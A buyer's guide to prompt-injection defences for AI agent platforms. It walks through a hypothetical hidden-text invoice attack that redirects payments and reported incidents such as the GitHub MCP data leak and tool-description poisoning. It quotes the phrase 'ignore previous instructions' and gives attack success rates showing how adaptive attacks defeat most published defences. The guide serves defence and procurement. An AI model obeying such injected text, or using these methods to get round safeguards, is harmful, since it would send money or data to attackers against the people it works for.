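# Input boundary controls for AI agent platforms: what a buyer should ask for, check and test

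## What an agent reads, and why text in it can take control

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by using other software to search a mailbox, open a file, query a database or send a message. An agent platform is the product an organisation uses to build or run agents, and it includes the model, tools, links to outside systems, stored memory and administrative settings. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. Input boundary controls are the rules and mechanisms that decide which content may reach the agent and what authority that content carries. They matter because a sentence in an email or a PDF can redirect an agent much as an order from its owner would, and an agent that can prepare payments or send files may then do so for whoever wrote that sentence.

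### The parts of an agent, and the loop that joins them

Traficom's *Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026), guidance from Finland's transport and communications agency, lists a foundation model, prompts and tools as the components of an AI agent. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Prompts are instructions in ordinary language. They include the system prompt, which the organisation writes before anyone uses the agent, and whatever the user types. Tools are functions the model can call to fetch data, change something in another system or hand a job to another agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, also lists external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

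A hypothetical invoice agent in a mid-sized company's accounts department reads a shared mailbox, opens suppliers' attachments, looks up the matching purchase orders, drafts replies and prepares payments for a member of staff to release. It reaches the mailbox, the purchasing database and the payment system through connectors, the components that link an agent to outside systems.

The agent works in a loop. At each turn, ordinary software called the harness assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives before it produces its next output. For the invoice agent, that includes the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the task, a record of earlier turns and whatever the last tool returned. The model continues this text. If the continuation is a tool call (a request that software carry out an action or fetch data), the harness runs it, adds the result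 to the context and starts the next turn. The model has no direct access to the payment system. To pay a supplier, it produces a few lines of text with the name of a tool, an amount and an account number, and the harness runs the tool with those details.

An agent takes in outside content throughout a job. An attachment that it opens on the third turn can still be in the context when the model prepares a payment on the seventh. An agent that keeps notes between jobs can also store a false statement from one document and act on it weeks later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body for AI developers, warns that an agent can carry such a flawed premise forward long after the original source is gone.

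### Injection, direct and indirect, and ordinary misuse

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. In the direct form, someone types the text to the agent, usually to override the system prompt. In the indirect form, the attacker places the text in content the agent will read, and needs no access to the agent.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They attacked, among other systems, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open, and found that instructions on the page affected the model even when a human visitor could not see them. They also described how an attacker could publish such instructions for a search to retrieve, plant them in a code repository, email them to the victim or hide them in an image. A short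 injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one. These routes are still relevant, although the systems tested are long out of date. Traficom cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which commands inside emails could extract sensitive information. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

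Greshake and colleagues describe an injection route that blurs the line between direct and indirect. A user copies a passage from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot, unaware that the site has added an instruction to the copied text. The injection is direct in the sense that the user entered it, but what matters for security is who wrote the text. The useful term here is untrusted content, meaning anything that a person without authority over the agent could have written or altered, however it reached the agent.

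Ordinary misuse is a different problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The insider has access to the agent and makes the request openly, and the agent's permissions are too wide. A check on the insider's own rights before the agent deletes anything would prevent this.

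That check does little against indirect injection. When the invoice agent reads a hostile attachment, its user is an honest accounts clerk who is authorised to have payments prepared, and the attacker is not a user at all. A vendor that responds to a question about injection by describing its login and role system has explained only how it handles misuse.

### The missing boundary between instructions and data

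Buyers hear that injection is a bug awaiting a patch partly because software engineers have largely solved a similar problem. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued against that expectation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which starts from the older problem. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website asks for a surname and its program inserts the answer into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database run it, and so read or change records that should be out of reach.

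The fix is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the surname separately as the value for that blank. The database engine identifies the command before it fills in the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as a value. This protection does not depend on what the text contains, so nobody has to recognise the attack or keep a list of suspicious phrases.

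David C argues that a language model offers no place to put such a blank. His example is a recruitment system that instructs a model to score a CV against a job's requirements and then supplies the CV. A candidate hides a line in it telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. To the developer, the first text is an instruction and the second is data. Inside the model, in his words, "there is only ever 'next token'": the system prompt and the CV form one sequence, and the model predicts what follows from all of it. Developers can mark the data, train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, or try to detect attacks, and he regards each of these as an attempt to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have it. (He is warier still of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword.)

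David C bases his argument on how models work and reports no experiment of his own. He also hedges his forecast, saying it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection. A well-trained model may still resist most attempts, though how many has to be measured. But even a low attack success rate does not give the protection of a parameterised query, because an attacker can send a hundred invoices and needs only one to work. The argument also covers only the model. Software around the model can enforce a boundary, and David C wants designers to put more effort into deterministic controls there, which are checks by ordinary software whose result does not depend on a model's judgement.

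He also worries that generative AI will follow the same course as SQL injection. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, and the attacks peaked around 2010, by which time much of the web relied on SQL and few sites were protected.

### The confused deputy

David C replaces the SQL comparison with another idea from computer security, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

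The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a commercial computing service. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills.

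Hardy argued that the compiler failed because it held authority from two sources, the customer and the system, and had no way to keep them apart. He also noticed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only later, when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The same thing can happen to an agent. An invoice agent that only summarises the mailbox can at worst mislead its readers. Once an administrator connects it to the payment system, an attacker has a reason to trick it into making payments, even if the model hasn't changed.

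Hardy had a remedy because the compiler wrote to files at identifiable points in its code. A programmer could tie each write to the right authority, using the system's for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output. A model has no such points, because the clerk's request and the supplier's PDF both feed into every word of its output. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises estimating the damage by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He adds that if an organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after it has reduced it, the task may not suit a language model.

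### One hostile attachment

Suppose an attacker has got into a real supplier's email account and wants the invoice agent to pay the wrong bank.

1. The attacker sends an invoice for a genuine order, with the correct amount and order number. At the foot of the PDF, in white type on a white page, is a paragraph addressed to automated systems: the supplier has changed banks, the accounts team has already verified the new details, and payment should go to the account below.
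2. The mail connector collects the message. The shared mailbox is an allowed source, a place from which the agent may read, and that permission covers every message in it.
3. Software extracts the text of the PDF. Plain text has no colour, so the white paragraph comes out looking like all the others.
4. The harness adds the text to the context. The model calls for the purchase order, and it matches.
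5. The model composes the payment call. If the injection works, the call contains the right supplier, the right amount and the attacker's account number.
6. The harness checks that the call is well formed and that the agent has permission to prepare payments. Both are true, and the payment joins the queue for release.
7. The agent saves the "new" bank details to memory, and next month's honest invoice goes to the attacker as well.

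Only the fifth step depends on how the model responds to the hostile text, which varies with the model, the wording and the number of tries. The other steps are ordinary software working as designed. The record afterwards also looks ordinary. In a similar scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log appears to show a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection.

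Attackers are already trying something close to this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers research that the security company Barracuda published in October 2026, including an invoice email with hidden text that told an AI summariser to add a false priority action changing a vendor's payment details. An employee still had to read the summary and wire the money, whereas the invoice agent would fill in the account number itself. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign behind its research was, and it sells email security, so its account is better evidence that such emails exist than that they are common.

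### Who controls what

Four parties had some control over that sequence, though one company may fill several of the roles.

| Party | What it controls | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, including how strongly the model favours its operator's instructions over text in documents | How often the white paragraph succeeds |
| Platform vendor | The harness, connectors, memory and logs, and the settings open to an administrator | Whether the platform can hold a payment call for approval, or record which file an account number came from |
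| Integrator | The system prompt, the choice of tools and the permissions behind each connector | Whether the payment tool accepts any account number or only those on the supplier register |
| Buyer | The task, the data and money within reach, and the people who approve actions | Whether the agent prepares payments at all |

The Frontier Model Forum divides the roles differently, into developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties whose services the agent interacts with, and users. It says developers still have work to do on defences against prompt injection, while deployers can already use established controls such as isolated execution environments and minimal access rights. It also notes that a failure can do more damage when a user has granted more permissions. The Forum represents model developers, who have an interest in how blame is assigned, but its view of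 the engineering is consistent with the NCSC post.

The list has no separate place for the integrator, the firm that assembles the agent for a customer, and responsibility is most easily lost there. In the invoice case, the model developer can point to the platform's approval feature, the vendor can point to the integrator who left it off, and the integrator can point to a specification that didn't cover bank details. Traficom tells buyers to define responsibilities clearly in the tender terms. Only the buyer can decide whether to use an agent for the task at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and preparing payments from emailed documents hardly fits that description. A company that goes ahead anyway needs better evidence than it would for a low-risk task such as sorting newsletters.

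### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a vendor assures the company that no payment can go to a new bank account without a person's approval. That assurance could take any of four forms, some more valuable than others.

The weakest evidence is the vendor's statement, on a web page or in a sales meeting. It shows only what the vendor is willing to claim, and is more useful if the vendor will repeat it in a contract. David C advises particular caution about claims that a product can "stop" prompt injection, and prefers suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

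Documentation is more useful when it specifies which tool calls trigger an approval, what the default is, who can turn approvals off and which versions include them, because a buyer can check whether these details are correct. They are still the vendor's own account, and a manual may describe a feature that the customer's licence doesn't include.

A setting the buyer can inspect is evidence about the buyer's own system. For example, an administrator can see in the console that approval is turned on for the payment tool and which roles it applies to. The console doesn't show whether there is a way around that approval, such as a general-purpose database tool that can edit the supplier register directly.

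The company needs a repeatable test for that. The tester writes down the configuration, the hostile documents, the number of attempts and what counts as a failure, so that someone else can run the same procedure and compare results. The number of attempts needed depends on the protection being tested. If ordinary software blocks every unknown account number, a handful of well-chosen cases, including unusual routes, can be convincing. If the protection is the model's tendency to disregard the white paragraph, one successful run proves very little, because the same model may respond differently to the next attempt or to a reworded attack.

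Many questionnaires mix questions about a supplier's practices with questions about controls a buyer can test. One question in Traficom's procurement checklist is whether the supplier has sufficient threat-modelling practices for risks such as prompt injection, and most suppliers will answer yes. Another is whether the platform can require human confirmation between tool calls. A buyer can ask to see that control switched on, then test it by sending the platform an invoice.

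## Allowed sources: deciding what content reaches the agent

The hostile invoice could reach the agent only because an administrator had connected the shared mailbox, which put the mailbox on the source allow-list. On a sound platform, software refuses any read from a source that isn't on that list. This control is deterministic, and a short list keeps many strangers away from the model. But the danger comes from whoever can write to an allowed source, and allowing a mailbox lets in messages from anyone who knows its address.

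### From the settings page to the context

Content from any source goes through much the same stages. Someone registers the source, software checks the sender or owner, a connector fetches the item and a parser turns it into text. The platform then attaches a provenance label, and the harness places the text in the agent's context.

Registration is the most dependable stage. The platform can limit an agent to one folder or mailbox and refuse everything else by default. It can't determine whether that source was a sensible choice, or whether people have since started using it for something else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that incomplete or outdated allow-lists can give agents more access than the organisation intended. They also warn about platforms that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit a permission that is out of date. A platform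 should therefore check the list at every read, so that removing a source takes effect at once.

The next check is on the sender or owner. Email authentication lets the receiving system check that a message came through the domain in its address, and a file store records which account saved a document. These checks stop crude impersonation, but they establish only which account sent or saved something. They would not have stopped the attacker in the invoice example, who was using the supplier's real account.

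When an agent fetches content, a permitted address can lead to another address. A web page may redirect. Model Context Protocol is a standard that connects agents to tools, and the *Tools* (2026) part of its specification also allows a tool to return a link for the agent's software to fetch. The platform has to check each new address against the list, as well as the first.

Parsing a file or page into text may give the agent words that a person looking at the same document never sees. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found more than 15,000 injections in web pages and judged about 87% of them invisible to a human visitor. Most were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code or the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. Others were in text that matched its background, was tiny or was behind another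 element.

The team then took 100 of these injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the displayed page. The likely reason is that the structure includes clues that a sentence was hidden, which extraction to plain text removes. Full HTML also scored 1.1%, but a fifth of those runs failed, largely because the page was too long for the model, so full HTML looks safer in this test than it is. The models only had to summarise, and the injections were ones people had already published, so the rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. They do suggest that a vendor's choice of parser can change how often the same model follows the same injection.

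A parser can drop comments, metadata and invisible text, and it can reject unusual file formats. It can't remove an instruction written in visible text unless it also judges what the words mean, and it won't catch every method of hiding one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on attacks and found that 27 focused on making the injected text hard to notice, for instance by encoding it, placing it in an image or burying it among retrieved documents and logs.

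The platform should then attach a provenance label, a record of where a piece of data came from, which software keeps outside the model. For the invoice, the label could include the connector, the message, the sending account, the result of the authentication check and the time of arrival. Software can record all of these directly, but it cannot determine who wrote the white paragraph, so the label should read "arrived by email from this account" without naming an author.

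Vendors sometimes describe markers in the prompt as labels. An attacker can imitate these markers because they are text, but nothing in a PDF can rewrite a label stored in a separate database. A label doesn't block anything by itself, so other software has to check it before a tool call runs.

Finally, the harness decides which fetched text to include. A classifier may scan the text for signs of attack at this stage. Once included, the text can affect anything the model writes, so leaving out material the task doesn't need protects the agent better than adding any warning to it.

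### Email and uploaded files

The invoice agent's mailbox has to accept messages from outside, but the platform can limit which ones reach the agent. It could pass on only authenticated messages from accounts in the supplier register and leave the rest for a person. That would stop an opportunist who found the accounts address on a website, but not an attacker who has taken over a supplier's account, or hostile text that an honest supplier forwards from someone else.

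Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, observes that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. If an agent starts work whenever an email arrives, the attacker needs no help from the victim and can choose when the attack starts.

A login identifies the person who uploaded a file but not who wrote it, so uploads can look safer than they are. A clerk might upload an invoice that was written by a supplier or altered by someone else. If the platform labels every upload "provided by user" and treats it like a typed request, it gives an outsider's document the authority of an instruction from staff. The label needs separate fields for the uploader and the file's origin, with the origin set to "unknown" unless software can establish it.

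### Web pages

Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl to find out what injections people plant on the public web. Common Crawl is a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. The teams first looked for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most early matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection, so the teams used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each passage and whether it was out of place in its document. People then reviewed the results.

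Much of what Google's teams found in the remainder was fairly mild, including pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents off a site. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on a user's machine, but these mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

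Google gave no counts, so its 32% rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or roughly eight in a million. Across all their sources, about 4,000 of the injections were attempts by sites to protect personal information or copyright. They traced about 80% of injections to the sites' own operators and only 1.4% to user contributions such as comments.

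The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Both studies drew mainly on Common Crawl, which misses most social media and other pages behind a login, where users post a great deal of text. Both began by searching for known wording, so they undercount anything worded unusually. A rate per million pages also hardly applies to an attacker who has chosen a company and can send its agent a link.

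The invoice agent doesn't need the open web, so its administrator should switch browsing off. An agent that does research has to browse. Restricting it to named sites helps, but if a permitted site has product reviews or a public forum, the agent can still read text from anyone who registers there.

### Search indexes over company documents

Many agents find company documents through a search index. Software copies each document, cuts it into passages and retrieves those that seem relevant to the task. Wang and colleagues report that most security research treats this material as trusted, while some studies treat it as a possible route for attacks. Wang and colleagues class it as "partially trusted".

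A single level of trust for a whole index makes little sense, because staff routinely save outsiders' files in internal stores. If a clerk moves a supplier's price list from the mailbox into the contracts folder, the document gets an internal address and an employee's name as its owner, and the index may present its text as company knowledge. Filtering by reading rights doesn't help, since the agent is allowed to read the folder. The platform would have to keep the label showing the file's original source and copy it onto every passage. If the clerk downloads the file and saves it again, ordinary software will probably lose that label, and the platform should then mark the origin as unknown.

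Indexes also keep copies of source content, so passages from a file store may stay searchable after an administrator disconnects it, until the platform removes them. Disconnecting a source should therefore delete its passages from the index, or at least block their retrieval.

### Tool results

A lookup in the company's own database can return text written by outsiders. For example, a purchase order may include a delivery note that the supplier typed into a web portal, and the lookup returns the note along with the price.

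Software can check the form of a tool's result. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, whoever runs a tool may publish an output schema, which lists the fields in a result and their types. The server must follow the schema, and the software receiving the result should validate it. Validation can guarantee that an amount is a number, but it doesn't check what the sentences in a text field say. The specification also recommends giving the model tools' error messages so that it can correct its mistakes, which makes error text another route into the context. In a controlled programming task, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, found that models obeyed identical text far more often when a service returned it as live feedback than when it was in a file.

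A trustworthy tool can deliver hostile text. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a May demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs on GitHub, a service where developers store code in repositories. An agent was connected to a user's public and private repositories through GitHub's official tool server. Anyone can post an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing an injection.

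The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted one, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository, where the attacker could read it. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

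Nobody had tampered with the tool, so Invariant Labs says GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. The firm, which sells software for detecting such attacks, used demonstration repositories and a model that newer ones have replaced, and it gave no success rate. Even so, GitHub (2025) acknowledged this attack route three months later. When it introduced scanning for secrets in tool calls involving public repositories, it said that issues and comments in those repositories can embed instructions that trick agents.

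A narrower allow-list would have kept the private repositories out of the agent's reach, so the attacker could have stolen much less. It would still have let the planted issue through, because the issue was in the repository the user had asked about.

### Tool descriptions

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The platform normally places these descriptions in the context so that the model can choose a tool. Whoever runs the server can therefore write text that the model reads.

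In tool-description poisoning, an attacker abuses that opportunity. For example, a currency converter's description might include an instruction to send the supplier's bank details to the converter for checking before preparing any payment. The text can influence the model even if the user never asks for a conversion. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents are also more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and they recommend a standard format that avoids such language. They also describe "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. The MCP specification offers limited protection against this because it doesn't require tool names or server names to be unique across servers.

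A server can also supply annotations, which are short statements about a tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data. The specification requires client software to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and an earlier edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), extends the caution to descriptions of tool behaviour generally. The protocol's maintainers explain in a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026), that a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. They add that most client software treats a server as trusted once it is installed. Proposals for standard annotations on trust and sensitivity were still drafts in March 2026, so a buyer should not assume that one vendor's platform can interpret another's provenance labels.

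Approval at installation is weak protection because the Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. To prevent silent changes, a platform can store a fingerprint of each tool definition the administrator approved, check it against the definition the server sends, and suspend the tool if even one character differs. This check doesn't catch a description that was already hostile when the administrator approved it, and somebody has to read the new text each time a supplier makes a legitimate update.

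### Stored memory

When the invoice agent reads back the false bank details it saved, the email they came from may be gone. A "written by the agent" label would then hide that a stranger supplied them.

Software can record which items were in the context when the agent wrote a note, but it can't reliably determine which of them the note came from, because the model paraphrases and combines what it reads. The safe rule is to give the note the least trusted label among those items. This will mark many harmless notes as external, which is a nuisance if the agent depends on them. For payments, it is simpler to do without memory and look up the supplier register each time. If a company keeps memory on, an administrator should be able to see each note with its label and expiry date, and delete every note that followed from a given message.

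### Messages from other agents

Suppose a second agent sorts the company's mail and passes a summary of each invoice to the invoice agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, checking every exchange cryptographically, and refusing unregistered agents. Those measures deal with impostors and altered messages.

They don't show that the contents are reliable. The mail-sorting agent may be genuine and working as designed, and still repeat the supplier's false bank details in its summary. If the invoice agent receives only the sender's identity, external text ends up labelled internal just because another agent passed it on. The message should carry the labels of whatever the sending agent read, and a platform that can't pass them on should label the whole message external.

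### A source table for the invoice agent

The company can put its decisions for all these routes in one table. The settings below are one cautious arrangement.

| Source | Who can write to it | Default state | Label | What its content may influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox and attachments | Anyone with the address | On for registered suppliers; a person sees the rest | External, with sending account | Which order to look up; the draft reply |
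| Files uploaded by staff | Often an outsider, whoever uploads them | On for PDFs only | Origin unknown, with uploader | Same as the mailbox |
| Purchase order database | Purchasing staff; suppliers through delivery notes | On, without the notes | Internal record | The amount to pay |
| Supplier register | Named finance staff | On, read-only | Internal record | The bank account to pay |
| Search index of contracts | Staff, and the authors of files they save | On for signed contracts | Label of the original file | Payment terms shown to the clerk |
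| Web pages | Anyone | Off | External | Nothing |
| Tool descriptions and error messages | Whoever runs the tool server | On for approved tools and versions | Server and version | Which approved tool to call, and whether to retry |
| Stored memory | The agent, from anything it has read | Off | Least trusted item in the context | Nothing |
| Messages from the mail-sorting agent | That agent, and the writers of the mail it reads | On; all other agents off | External, with sending agent | The order in which invoices are handled |

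Admission controls can enforce the third and fourth columns. The last column lists what the company intends, which only checks on the payment call itself can enforce while the email text and the payment task share a context. The most important entry is the bank account. If a supplier really has changed banks, a member of staff confirms it by telephone and updates the register without involving the agent.

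### Evidence to request

A buyer should ask the vendor for a list of every route by which text or images can enter the agent's context, including error messages, tool descriptions and anything the platform itself adds. For each route, the vendor should state whether it is on by default, who can change that, and what label the content receives. The buyer can check the list by asking for the full context from one test job and matching each part to a listed route. If any part has no match, the list is incomplete.

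For labels, the test job can use an invoice with a line of white text. The vendor should show what its parser extracted and the label on that line, then show that the line keeps the label after someone saves the invoice to the contracts folder and the index copies it. For tool descriptions, the vendor can change one word of a tool's description on a test server and show that the platform suspends the tool.

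To test whether the platform refuses a disabled source, the tester puts a document containing a unique phrase in a file store, lets the platform index it and then disables the store. The tester then asks the agent for the document by name, by direct link, through search and through any connected agent. The log should show that software refused each read, and the phrase should appear nowhere in the context. A reply from the agent that it can't open the file is not sufficient evidence, because a model can generate that reply even when the document is in its context.

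## Marking, training and filtering: defences that act on the text

An email from an allowed mailbox ends up in the same context as the clerk's request, and the model may follow any instruction in the email. Developers can make this less likely without redesigning the agent. Marking changes how outside text looks to the model, training changes how the model responds to it, and filtering uses a separate program to look for attacks and block them. Nearly all of these defences depend on a model's judgement at some point, so they can lower the attack success rate but can't guarantee that an attack will fail.

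### Marking outside text

The best-known form of marking is spotlighting, which Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft described in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Software alters the outside text before adding it to the context, and the system prompt tells the model how to recognise the altered text and not to follow instructions in it. Delimiting puts one symbol before the document and another after it. Datamarking replaces the spaces between words with a symbol, so that "pay by Friday" becomes "pay^by^Friday". Encoding rewrites the whole document in a scheme such as base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols and which a capable model can still read.

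The Microsoft team wrote 1,000 documents containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword, and counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task altogether. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, more than half of the attacks worked. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document barely helped, and delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding to zero. On a question-answering task, the rate was 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

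Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse, though GPT-4 mostly handled it, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. Encoding would need particular care in an invoice agent, because a model that misreads one encoded digit can pay the wrong account.

The researchers advise against using delimiters alone. An attacker who learns the closing symbol can type it into the document and continue writing as if the document had ended. Choosing a new random marker for each request prevents this. However, the experiment tested only models from 2023 or earlier, and every attack was a variation on one simple instruction.

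It isn't clear why marking works. Hines and colleagues suppose that it helps the model distinguish its sources, but they admit they lack a clear explanation. Google tried inserting markers every eight characters in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes their effect mainly to breaking up the words of the attack, which made the model less likely to recognise them as a command. If so, the protection depends on how a model splits up text, and a buyer shouldn't assume that it will work with another model or language.

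### Training the model to rank instructions

Under an instruction hierarchy, a model learns to weight instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares an ordinary language model to a computer that runs every program with full administrative rights, and proposes privilege levels like an operating system's. If a tool result conflicts with the user's request, the model should follow the user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the original as a three-level scheme that its developers taught to GPT-3.5 using artificial examples of conflicting instructions.

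This training works only if the harness labels text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that model developers deliberately teach models to give more influence to text with a privileged label. If a platform pastes a supplier's email into the clerk's message, the model will tend to treat the email as the clerk's own words, and the training then helps the attacker.

In *StruQ* (2024), short for structured queries, Chen, Piet and colleagues combined training with a deterministic step. Their software separates instructions from data with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge them exactly. They trained two small open models on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data, where the correct answer ignored that instruction. The success rate of hand-written attacks fell from as high as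 96% to 2% or less. Attacks that a program had optimised for each task succeeded more often, the strongest in more than half of cases. A standard test of answer quality showed almost no loss.

*SecAlign* (2024) uses preference training instead. Each training example contains a task with an injected instruction and two possible answers, one to the real task and one to the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Software can produce these examples by joining existing texts, without human labelling. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign originally reduced the success rate of both hand-written and optimised attacks to nearly zero.

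### Filtering inputs, tool results and outputs

An injection classifier is usually a small model that reads a passage and scores how closely it resembles an attack. If the score exceeds a threshold, software blocks the passage, deletes it or refers it to a person.

A filter's position determines what it can catch. A filter on incoming messages may scan the supplier's email but not the attached PDF. A filter on tool results would scan the white paragraph after the parser had extracted it. A filter on outputs checks only the payment call, which looks ordinary if it has the right supplier, the right amount and a plausible account number.

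Output checks work better when the buyer can specify exactly what the software should look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against a program that kept revising its attacks to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary application code checked the model's replies, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. For the invoice agent, an equivalent check would compare each account number with the supplier register.

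Some vendors also offer lists of blocked phrases, which David C distrusts because an attacker can always reword the injection. Lists also catch innocent text, such as a supplier's "Please ignore our previous invoice", which is a normal request but closely resembles a classic injection.

Defences that separate instructions from data can't catch hostile text that contains no instruction. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives examples from agents that write research reports, including persuasive rewriting and true but selectively chosen evidence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites tests in which detectors largely missed web attacks that had no explicit instructions. A false account number printed in the usual place on an invoice would also contain no instruction. Wang and colleagues found a related gap in the defences they surveyed,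 whose designers gave little thought to tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. Processing invoices is one of those tasks.

### When the attacker adapts

The low attack success rates in these papers came mostly from tests that used fixed lists of attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

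Besides spotlighting and StruQ, the 12 included prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, and Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. Four were filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Two others look for changes in a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of attack. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless task in place of the user's, and if the same tool call appears in both runs, the call is treated as coming from the outside text. The last two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

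All the attacks used the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to choose changes in wording, so the attacker needs access to those calculations. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes. Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. The team also ran a public competition, in which people defeated every challenge.

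The attack success rate against StruQ rose from 2% or less with hand-written attacks to 100% in the cases the team tried. Against Meta-SecAlign, it rose from 2% to 96%. The table shows the defences the team added to Gemini 2.5 Pro for tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted injections.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
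|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

The comparison favours the attacker in some respects. The team allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's score. An outsider emailing an invoice agent normally learns only whether the money arrives. Nasr and colleagues also describe spotlighting as the use of delimiters, which is the version its inventors advise against. The 99% figure is therefore weaker evidence about datamarking or encoding. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text.

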